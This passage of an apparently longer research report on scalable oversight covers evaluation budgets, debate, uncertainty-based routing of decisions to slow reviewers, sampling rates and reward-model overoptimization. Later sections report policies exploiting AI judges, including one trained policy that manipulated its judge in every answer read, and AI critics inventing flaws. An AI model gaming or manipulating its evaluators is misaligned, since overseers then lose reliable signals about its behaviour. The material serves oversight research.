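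Confidence was a cheaper signal of accuracy. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time but made up only 27.6% of the total. A developer who trained only on these would get more accurate labels but might lose most of the difficult cases.

### When assistance misleads

AI judges gained much less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a developer who used it as the overseer would have paid for the debates and received worse labels.

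A single adviser lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. The test was harsh, because the adviser had to defend the false statement half of the time, which an honest adviser wouldn't do, but it shows how much harm a persuasive mistake can cause.

Discussion among copies of the same model was also risky. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, 54% of the judges who held the minority view changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. When most of a panel started with a true belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Seven-member panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Counting independent votes avoids the pressure to agree and costs less than a discussion.

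Critiques written by AI models have a similar weakness. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier experiments found that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics sometimes invented problems. Reviewers then have to spend time ruling these out. If a reviewer believes a critic that repeatedly invents the same kind of problem, the labels will contain a systematic error. The paper also describes a comparison of oversight methods in four games, including a debate game and one about hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system under review, debate succeeded most often, but every method became less reliable as that system grew stronger.

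People also find it hard to use help from a system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of this situation. In one, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and half of them also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The researchers concluded that it is hard to give such judges meaningful help. An overseer who trusts the assistant may stop looking for its mistakes, and a longer review would then repeat them.

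A developer can test assistance the same way as extra time. The pilot would include cases with known answers, including some that the assistant gets wrong. If assisted reviewers do better overall but worse on the cases the assistant gets wrong, they are avoiding some of their own mistakes but adopting some of the assistant's.

### Quick labels with a few deep corrections

A developer can split the budget between shallow and deep evaluations. Many quick labels can train a first predictor, and a few slow ones can teach a second model where the quick ones go wrong. This second model learns a correction for each decision, whereas the corrected estimate described earlier fixes the predictor's average error.

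The budget model shows when this works. At 256 hours, quick and slow evaluations each give an error of 0.042 on their own. Suppose the developer spends 56 hours on 3,360 quick evaluations and 200 hours on 200 slow ones. If the correction is much easier to learn than the verdict itself, with k = 10 instead of 100, and the errors simply add up, the total is

0.05² + 100 × 0.25 / 3,360 + 10 × 0.10 / 200 = 0.0025 + 0.0074 + 0.005 = 0.015

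That is about a third of the error from either kind alone. If the correction were as hard to learn as the verdict, the last term would be 0.05 and the total 0.06, which is worse than either kind alone. The mixture has lower error as long as k for the correction is below about 63. The correction is easy to learn if quick reviewers' mistakes follow a simple rule, such as trusting forged letterheads. If they go wrong for many unrelated reasons, the model has to learn almost everything again from the slow labels.

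*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats a related choice in which the developer can buy a person's preference between two AI-generated outputs for 1 unit, or the preference and the true outcome together for ρ units. The budget then has to satisfy

ρ × (number of true outcomes) + (number of preferences alone) ≤ B

If ρ is 60, each true outcome takes the place of 60 preferences.

#### Learning where the quick labels fail

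Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, analysed mathematically how to combine cheap and expensive labels. In their example, a medical resident labels images cheaply but makes some mistakes, and a physician provides expensive labels that are treated as correct. The algorithm trains a *difference classifier* to predict where the two would disagree, then sends those images to the physician and the rest to the resident.

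A simple version of this can fail no matter how much data it gets. If the difference classifier misses a type of image that the resident always mislabels, the wrong labels enter the training set, and more images only add more wrong labels. A false alarm is less serious because the physician only has to label one image unnecessarily. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore set a strict limit on missed disagreements and have the difference classifier flag as few images as possible within that limit.

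Training the difference classifier to miss so few disagreements could itself take a lot of the physician's time. To limit this, the algorithm tracks which classifiers remain plausible given the labels so far. Images on which they all agree need no further labels, so it trains the difference classifier only on the rest, and retrains it each round as that set changes. The target error halves each round. When no classifier can match the physician perfectly, each halving takes about four times as many labels for the main classifier but only about twice as many for the difference classifier, so the difference classifier's labels become relatively few as the target gets stricter.

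The method saves the physician's labels only if a difference classifier can catch nearly all of the disagreements while flagging a small part of the images still in question. If it flagged every image, the physician would have to label as much as before. For example, when classifiers separate points with a flat boundary in d dimensions, the bound on the physician's labels falls by a factor of about √d if the flagged region is no larger than the best classifier's error rate. With 100 dimensions, that is about a tenfold saving, but it drops to twofold if the flagged region is five times as large. These are ratios between theoretical limits that ignore constants and logarithms, so they aren't forecasts for a real project.

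The savings can also run out if the resident errs mainly on borderline images. The difference classifier then flags few images in early rounds, when the algorithm is still learning the easy distinctions. Later the algorithm needs labels mostly for borderline images, and nearly all of those images go to the physician. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest switching to the physician alone at that stage.

Their method is designed for systematic mistakes and works less well on random ones, because nobody can predict which images a tired resident will mislabel. Chen (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, removed the assumption that a good difference classifier exists. The algorithm covers randomly corrupted labels and doesn't need to know the weak labeller's accuracy in advance.

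#### The cost of a mixed design

Suppose a developer wants labels as good as those from slow review for 6,000 decisions. At an hour each, reviewing them all would take 6,000 hours. Instead, the developer could collect quick labels for all of them in 100 hours, then have an overseer spend 500 hours reviewing a random 500 to train a difference classifier. If the classifier flags 15% of the other 5,500, the overseer reviews 825 more. The total is 1,425 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to review everything. If it flags 80%, the total is 5,000 hours, and the developer saves only a sixth of the time.

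The 500 random reviews have to include enough wrong quick labels to learn from. An error rate of 10% would give about 50 examples, but a rate of 1% would give about five, too few to show what the errors have in common. The mixture therefore works best when quick reviewers make frequent mistakes of a few recognisable kinds.

*ACT as Human* (2025) used an AI model as the quick labeller. A model then checked the labels and flagged those that were probably wrong, and people corrected them. If the AI labels 85% of the items correctly, a perfect check would flag only the other 15%. The actual check missed some mistakes, so models trained on the corrected labels did slightly worse than models trained on fully correct ones. Adding 10% to the human budget almost closed this gap on four of the six datasets and reduced it considerably on the other two.

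The developer still needs to know how many errors the check misses, which requires slow reviews of some unflagged decisions. If the overseer reviews 300 of these at random and finds no mistake in the quick labels, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged labels are wrong. At an hour each, these reviews would add 300 hours to the 1,425.

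## When should the system choose which decisions get the slow evaluation?

A difference classifier predicts where a cheap labeller went wrong and sends those decisions to the slow evaluator. The system can also choose decisions using the predictor's own uncertainty estimates. The best rule depends on what the developer wants from the reviews. If a review replaces the prediction, it makes sense to review the decisions the predictor is most likely to get wrong. If the developer also needs the reviews to measure how good the predictor is overall, every decision needs some chance of review.

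### Asking when a reward model is unsure

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines two AI evaluators. The fast one is a reward model with 8 billion parameters that outputs a preference between two answers in a single pass. The slow one is the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which evaluates the pair when the reward model's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold.

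A reward model can be unsure because two answers are about equally good, and then a slower judge won't help much. It can also be unsure because the pair is unlike its training data, and then a judge with broader knowledge may do much better. Xu and colleagues use only this unfamiliarity to decide when to ask:

u = √(1 + λ × φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of numbers that summarises the pair, λ is a constant, and Σ is a matrix calculated from the training data. Each training pair shrinks Σ in the direction of its own φ. The uncertainty u is therefore close to 1 for a pair that resembles many training pairs, and larger for one that resembles few. The calculation needs one pass through one model, while some other methods run several models and compare their outputs.

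To test whether selecting pairs by u works better than selecting them at random, the researchers also sent equal numbers of random pairs to DeepSeek-R1. They used RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to mislead judges that rely on style.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
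| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending a random 44.1% of the pairs to the slow judge captured 45% of its advantage, while sending the same number of uncertain pairs captured 69%.

DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on the uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls takes more time. At the 44.1% rate, the evaluation took 3,007 seconds with uncertain pairs and 2,615 with random ones. Interpolation between the measured points suggests that uncertain pairs would give about 79% accuracy in 2,615 seconds, so the advantage at equal time is about two points instead of nearly five. On the easier RewardBench, the advantage at equal time was about 1.5 points, and choosing the uncertain pairs could also save time. Sending 274 uncertain pairs took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, while sending 1,270 random pairs took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

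Using the slow evaluation selectively can be more accurate than using it every time. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, DeepSeek-R1 alone was right 95.5% of the time, and combining it with the reward model raised that to 98.3%. The reward model was already slightly more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 on these questions, so it made sense to use the reward model for the familiar ones.

Xu and colleagues then used the combination to train a policy. The policy wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and training favoured the answers that won their comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by a strong AI judge, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone. Sending 18.3% of the comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, chosen by uncertainty, raised it to 29.8%, while sending a similar number chosen at random raised it to 28.5%. These gains are small, and sending 6.4% at random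 lowered the win rate to 26.5%, which suggests that chance explains part of the differences.

The 18.3% came to 21,363 comparisons, which would take one person about 1,780 hours at five minutes each. The paper suggests sending only the most uncertain cases to human annotators and adding their labels to the reward model's training data.

### A model that decides when to reason

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for both the fast and the slow evaluation. The model reads two answers and first gives a verdict, A or B, as a single token. If it is unsure, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model reasons in writing before giving a new verdict.

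Two measurements determine whether the model reasons. One is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The other detects probability assigned to tokens that aren't verdicts. The model reasons only if both measurements indicate less confidence than they did, on average, for the training cases it judged correctly. The table gives the scores of the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Benchmark | Always fast | Always slow | Model chooses | Tokens saved compared with always slow |
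|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5% |

The model kept all the benefit of reasoning but saved few tokens on hard questions. JudgeBench had the lowest scores of the three benchmarks and is the closest to the decisions a developer would want evaluated slowly, and the model still used almost 94% of the tokens on it.

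The slow evaluator in this experiment is a model, so a saving of a fifth is useful and the remaining evaluations are practical to run. The same saving would barely help a human overseer. If the research assistant still sent three quarters of its million decisions to five-hour reviews, the overseer would need 3.75 million hours. With human reviews, the developer usually has to choose the number of reviews first and then set the threshold to match, which leaves many uncertain decisions to the predictor.

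### Sending difficult cases to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a split between an AI rater and human raters at Google DeepMind. The raters had to decide whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were factually accurate. High-quality human raters supplied the correct labels for the 1,918 sentences in the test set.

The AI rater splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times and takes the majority verdict. Its confidence is the share of valid attempts that agree with the majority. The human raters were 475 people recruited online, who worked without help from the AI and together gave each sentence an average of 5.5 ratings.

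The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The 1.6-point improvement required only 15% of the human work. At the reported pace of about 25 ratings an hour, rating the 280 sentences 5.5 times each takes around 61 hours, compared with 419 hours for the whole set. But Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it was among the best on this same test set, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences. The ratings were also fairly quick, at under two and a half minutes each.

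The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI rater's work. Showing only its search results and selected quotations worked best. When the AI's verdict was right, individual accuracy on the difficult sentences rose from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when the verdict was wrong, accuracy didn't fall. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but people also agreed with more of its wrong verdicts. With only the search results and quotations, a majority of raters was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

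Some of that last gain may come from practice, since the assisted ratings came later and earlier participants could take part again. In a further round, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. Splitting the decisions between the AI and unassisted raters still worked, with a combined accuracy of 90.3%. A developer would have to keep measuring both the AI and the raters, because the best threshold and form of help can change as either improves.

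A system that uses the overseer's verdict on the current decision has to wait for it, unlike Christiano's counterfactual loop. A two-minute wait may be acceptable for checking a sentence, but a five-hour review would delay everything that depends on the answer.

### Choosing cases to learn from

Uncertain cases are also useful training data, but if the developer picks the 100 most uncertain decisions, many of them may be nearly identical.

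A developer could avoid this problem by using the uncertainty formula from Xu and colleagues. Adding a case to the training data shrinks Σ in that case's direction, which lowers the uncertainty of similar cases. The update depends on the model's prediction for the case, not on the reviewer's answer, so the developer could pick the most uncertain decision, update Σ, pick the next one, and assemble a varied set before anybody starts reviewing. The researchers did not test this and left retraining on the new labels to later work.

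### The best rates for an accurate average

The corrected average described earlier weights each reviewed decision by one divided by its chance of review. The average stays unbiased when that chance differs between decisions, as long as the developer knows each chance and none is zero. The developer can therefore review difficult decisions more often without biasing the average.

Let s be the expected size of the predictor's error on a decision (strictly, the root-mean-square error), and let r be the chance that the overseer reviews it. The decision contributes

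s² × (1/r − 1)

to the variance. Raising r slightly reduces this contribution at a rate of s²/r². If s²/r² is larger for one decision than for another, moving some review time to the decision with the larger value lowers the total variance. No such move helps once s/r is the same everywhere, so the best rates are proportional to the expected errors:

r = e × s / (average s)

where e is the average sampling rate.

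Suppose the predictor's error is 0.05 on 90% of decisions and 0.5 on the other 10%, and the overseer can review 1% of them. The average error is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095. The best rates are

easy decisions: 1% × 0.05 / 0.095 = 0.53%

hard decisions: 1% × 0.5 / 0.095 = 5.3%

With a uniform rate of 1%, the variance per decision is 99 × (0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.25), or about 2.7. With the unequal rates, it is about 0.9. The overseer still reviews about 100 out of 10,000 decisions, but 53 of them are hard instead of 10. A uniform sample would need about 300 reviews to match the precision of the unequal rates.

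The reviewed decisions are now harder than average, so the developer can't use them directly to measure the predictor's accuracy. In this example, the average squared error among the reviewed decisions would be about 0.13, five times the true average of 0.027. Weighting each review by 1/r corrects this bias too.

Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out how to set sampling rates when the formula gives a rate above 100%. The strong rater judges every case above a certain level of uncertainty, and below that level the rates stay proportional to the expected error. They tested the rule by estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's, with a small language model as the weak rater and a larger one standing in for human judges. For a typical error of 0.05, their rule needed about 40% of the budget that the strong rater needed alone.

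Most of that saving came from having a good weak rater. Unequal rates did only slightly better than the best uniform rate, because the weak rater's reported uncertainty varied little between comparisons. The advantage grew when the researchers kept only the most and least uncertain quarters of the comparisons. A rule based on the weak rater's true errors often did much better than one based on its reported uncertainty, so predictors with more accurate uncertainty estimates could improve results a lot.

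### Confident mistakes

If the system requests slow evaluation only when the predictor is uncertain, it will miss the predictor's confident errors. For example, a predictor that uses only a source's text may confidently classify a forgery as ordinary, so the system won't request the review that would expose it.

Such mistakes can be common even when confidence is informative. In the fact-checking study, the AI rater's confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning its accuracy rose in step with its confidence. The AI made about 236 mistakes on the 1,918 sentences. Based on the published accuracies, about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125, more than half, were on sentences where the AI's confidence was above the threshold, so better human raters could not have corrected them.

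Overconfidence also makes the estimate of the average noisier, because a rare review of a supposedly safe decision gets a very large weight. Suppose the predictor in the worked example has an error of 0.05 on the easy decisions, which is still quite accurate, but estimates that error at 0.001. The formula then sets the sampling rate for easy decisions to 0.02%, so each one reviewed counts for about 5,100. The variance per decision rises to 11.7, more than four times that of simple random sampling.

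Giving every decision a minimum chance of review limits the damage when the predictor's reported uncertainty is wrong. Suppose the developer uses half of the review budget on a uniform 0.5% sample and allocates the other half by reported uncertainty. In the overconfident case, the variance falls from 11.7 to about 0.9. This is close to the best possible value, partly by luck, because the combined rates happen to be almost ideal. If the predictor had reported its errors correctly, the mixture would give a variance of about 1.1, slightly worse than the 0.9 from following reported uncertainty alone. However wrong the reported uncertainties are, the variance can be at most about twice that of a uniform 1% sample, because every decision has at least a 0.5% chance of review.

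The minimum random rate also lets the overseer discover kinds of mistake that the predictor doesn't flag, but halving that rate doubles the number of bad decisions needed for a good chance of catching one.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) chooses the mixture of uniform and uncertainty-based rates from data instead of fixing it at half. The developer first labels a batch of cases and uses it to estimate where the predictor makes errors. The method then looks for the mixture that would give the lowest variance, allowing for the possibility that these error estimates are wrong. The less reliable the estimates seem, the closer the rates move to uniform. With enough data, and if the method finds the best mixture, the result is never less precise than uniform sampling or the original uncertainty-based rates.

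Li and colleagues tried this on a survey about approval of Joe Biden's political messaging in the 2020 election. When there was little data for learning where the model was wrong, sampling by uncertainty gave a less precise estimate than uniform sampling. The mixture was at least as good as either. The same pattern appeared when GPT-4o labelled texts for political bias, politeness and misinformation and stated its confidence, which was often too high. They acknowledge that their method is sensitive to how much error it allows for, and that a poor setting can leave the sampling rates too close to uniform or too far from it.

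### Asking less often over time

A fixed sampling rate takes as much human effort in the tenth year as in the first. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) that, under certain assumptions, an imitator can ask the person it learns from, called the demonstrator, less and less often and still keep disasters unlikely. The imitator acts in a world that never resets, so it can't practise an action and then undo the result.

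The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, the probability that it takes a given action itself is the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models assigns to that action. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Suppose three leading models give "use the source" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and give the remaining probability to "leave it out." The imitator uses the source with probability 0.7, leaves it out with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2. It would always ask if one model gave probability 1 to using the source and another gave probability 1 to leaving it out, and it would never ask if all the models agreed exactly.

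A parameter α sets how many models the imitator takes seriously, and a smaller α includes more of them. Let w be the prior weight of the true model and A the number of possible actions. If qₜ is the chance of asking at step t, the theorem states that

expected total of qₜ³ over all time ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the total is finite, the chance of asking must shrink towards zero, but the imitator might never stop asking. If qₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

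The probability that the true model stays among the leading models forever is at least 1 − α/w. As long as it stays there, the imitator is no more likely to take any given action on its own than the demonstrator would be. The main safety result follows from this. If an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is also limited. But making a disaster a thousand times less likely under the demonstrator lowers that limit by much less than a factor of a thousand.

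Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with an imagined travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation in only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

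The theorem guarantees far less than this. If all the models start with equal weight, its bound for the restaurant example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful in practice.

Christiano objected that the imitator may need a very large number of queries when the true model starts with a small weight w. Because α must be smaller than w, the formula's bound on queries grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If describing a careful overseer takes 100 bits and the weights halve with each additional bit, w is about 10⁻³⁰ and the bound exceeds 10¹²⁰.

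Cohen and colleagues accept that this dependence is a weakness in the worst case, and they don't know whether a better bound is possible. They say that starting with a period of pure observation can often reduce the problem. If half of the remaining models confidently predict the wrong action at each step, each observation roughly doubles the weight of the true model, and about 100 observations would make up for the 100 bits.

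The answer depends on wrong models making mistakes early. The paper also describes a case where it fails. Each wrong model agrees with the true one except at a single step, and that step is different for each model. Every observation then rules out only one model, so the true model gains weight very slowly. An overseer has reason to worry about this case, because a model that matches careful judgment on everything except one important decision would go undetected through a long period of observation.

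The theorem also assumes that one of the models on the list is exactly right, which the paper describes as often unrealistic for a real person. If none is, the leading models can all make the same wrong prediction about the overseer, and the imitator will then act without asking.

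## Does the prediction hold up when a system is trained to score well on it?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from cases that weren't chosen for their predicted scores. A policy that acts on the predictor takes the option with the highest score, and an option can score highest because it is good or because the predictor overrates it. Even if the predictor's errors cancel out over all the options, it will on average overrate the ones the policy chooses.

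### Why the chosen action is usually overrated

Suppose the research assistant chooses among 100 actions. Their true quality, which here means the overseer's deliberated judgment, averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The predictor adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the predicted score of the chosen action is about

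2.51 × 1.118 = 2.8

Quality makes up 1/1.25 = 80% of the variance in the scores. On average it makes up the same share of the winning score, so the action is really worth about

0.8 × 2.8 = 2.2

The predictor is unbiased across the 100 actions as a whole, but it overestimates the chosen one by about 0.56. Multiplying every score by 0.8 would correct the overestimate but wouldn't change which action is chosen. With 10,000 actions, the chosen one has a predicted score of 4.3 and is worth 3.4. The overestimate grows to about 0.9, but the assistant still gains from having more options.

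This reassuring result depends on large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that one action in 100 gets a score that is 10 points too high. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 actions has such an error, and that action will nearly always score highest. If only one action has the error, its real quality is 0 on average, no better than an action picked at random. If one action in 1,000 also scores 100 points too high, and the pattern continues, searching more actions mostly finds bigger errors.

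A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a system that accepts only options scoring above a threshold, where errors in the score are independent of quality. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted options back to that of unselected ones. If the errors have light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

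Developers often try to limit the problem by penalizing *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the original policy's. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A policy can behave as before almost all the time and occasionally produce an output whose score is far too high. Its average score is then very high and its divergence is close to zero, but its quality is no better than before.

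They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text generated by a language model looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found no extreme scores. But the favourable theorems require errors to be independent of quality, and real errors probably are not. A scale from 0 to 1 rules out unlimited errors, though a terrible action can still get a 1.

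### Early measurements of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is optimized for a reward model's score. Buying enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human overseer. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized policies against those. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose at first and then fell, a decline called *overoptimization*.

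Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The large model's score followed two curves, one for choosing the best of n answers and one for reinforcement learning:

best of n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly the policy improves at first, and β how quickly overoptimization sets in. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both how far the policy can usefully move and its maximum gain. Larger reward models had a lower β. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment with values up to 60,000.

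Independent normal errors can't explain why real quality declines, because with such errors it always rises with the predicted score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, the reward model may learn that longer answers are better, and the policy may then write answers far longer than any in that data.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. At five hours each, 2,000 reviews would take 10,000 hours. A current language model would probably need fewer comparisons, because it starts with more knowledge than the models of 2022.

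Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, then

gain ∝ √( smaller of log M and K )

A developer should therefore let the policy move about as far as log M, because moving less wastes some of the information in the labels and moving further risks overoptimization. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons and also scored the results. The formula fitted well for predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

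Cutting the number of comparisons from a million to a thousand halves log M, which lowers the attainable gain by only 29%. That is encouraging for anyone who samples rarely, but the formula may not hold for so few labels, given the threshold of 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found.

### Are slower judges harder to exploit?

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to fool than a fast reward model. It handles misleading input better: Xu and colleagues report that on the hardest part of RM-Bench, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, while a leading fast model was right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. But the benchmark's questions are fixed, so these results don't show how well a reasoning judge would hold up when a policy is continually trained to score well on it.

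In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. An AI judge scored each answer against a rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model that costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' verdicts. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured how many the whole panel rejected.

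| Subject | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The policy exploited the stronger judge less, but in the same ways. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited answers with claims they didn't make, and gave credit for being on roughly the right topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the mix of the three kinds was nearly the same for both judges.

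A better judge also didn't make up for gaps in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. No people evaluated the trained models, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

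Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a stranger result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their overseer, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9 to train smaller judges, and later evaluated the policies trained against those judges. The table compares four of the judges. An agreement score of 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test | Did GPT-OSS-120B also score the final policies highly? |
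|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, learned to reason by trial and error | 86.0 | No |
| 8B, first copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

The second and fourth judges did almost equally well on the fixed test but led to opposite results in training, so a developer who had only the test scores would have had no warning. Using larger judges that didn't reason delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Judges that reasoned for longer worked better, and the best one wrote about 980 tokens per verdict.

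The researchers then read more than 100 answers from a policy trained on a small reasoning judge. The policy had learned to manipulate the judge instead of answering the user, and it did so in every answer they read. GPT-OSS-120B gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the tactic. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons.

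Here the policy exploited the slower judge just as much, but in a different way. The small judge had learned to copy GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning closely enough to share its weaknesses, so the policy found outputs that both judges wrongly scored highly. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their stronger training judge and saw no such collapse. Their judge had to check specific criteria, which may have made it harder to manipulate, or their policy may not have found the weakness. In both studies, the evaluator's scores alone would have made the stronger judges look better than they were.

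### Reviewing the current policy's decisions

With rare sampling, the developer can draw the reviews from the decisions the current policy makes and retrain the predictor on them, as in Christiano's scheme on Arbital. The reviews then include the overrated actions. In the example with 100 actions, reviews of options picked at random would show an average error of zero. If the developer instead reviewed ten actions the policy chose, the average error would have a standard error of about 0.14, small enough to detect the overrating of 0.56.

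Retraining helps if the errors follow a pattern. If the predictor overrates sources with a professional layout, the reviews will show this, and the assistant will stop choosing sources for their layout. If the errors are pure noise, the predictor can learn only to lower its high scores, and the same actions will still score highest.

Gao and colleagues derived a similar result from their second formula. If a developer splits the training into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each, the total gain rises by

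β × d × log k

Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The part of the error that α describes, which includes selection of noise, stays the same. This derivation assumes that α and β are constant between rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the overseer. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, the overseer compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model. The gap between the small model's scores and the overseer's narrowed, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

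Keeping the labels from every round worked best. Using only the newest labels also clearly beat a single round, even though the reward model had no more labels than in the first round. Fresh labels therefore helped even without a larger total. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, whereas a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover under a better reward model. Fresh reviews therefore work best if the developer discards some of the policy's training.

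### When reviews arrive late

In these experiments, a model supplied the labels almost at once, but deliberated judgments take longer. Suppose the research assistant makes 10,000 decisions a day, the overseer reviews 0.1% of them, and each review takes two weeks because reviewers have to wait for replies and documents. Ten reviews start every day, so 140 are pending at any time. The newest completed label reflects the policy as it was two weeks ago, and the assistant has made 140,000 decisions since.

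Raising the sampling rate to 1% would give ten times as many labels, but the newest would still be two weeks old. The rate the developer needs depends on how long a label stays useful, which in turn depends on how fast the policy changes. Let N be the number of decisions per day, L the review time in days, T the number of days before the policy has changed too much for a label to help, and m the number of labels needed for retraining. The useful labels come from decisions made between L and T days ago, so the sampling rate must be at least

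e = m / (N × (T − L))

If retraining takes 280 labels, the example requires these rates:

| How long a label stays useful | Sampling rate needed | Reviews started per day |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 0.1% | 10 |
| 28 days | 0.2% | 20 |
| 21 days | 0.4% | 40 |
| 15 days | 2.8% | 280 |
| 14 days or less | No rate is enough | – |

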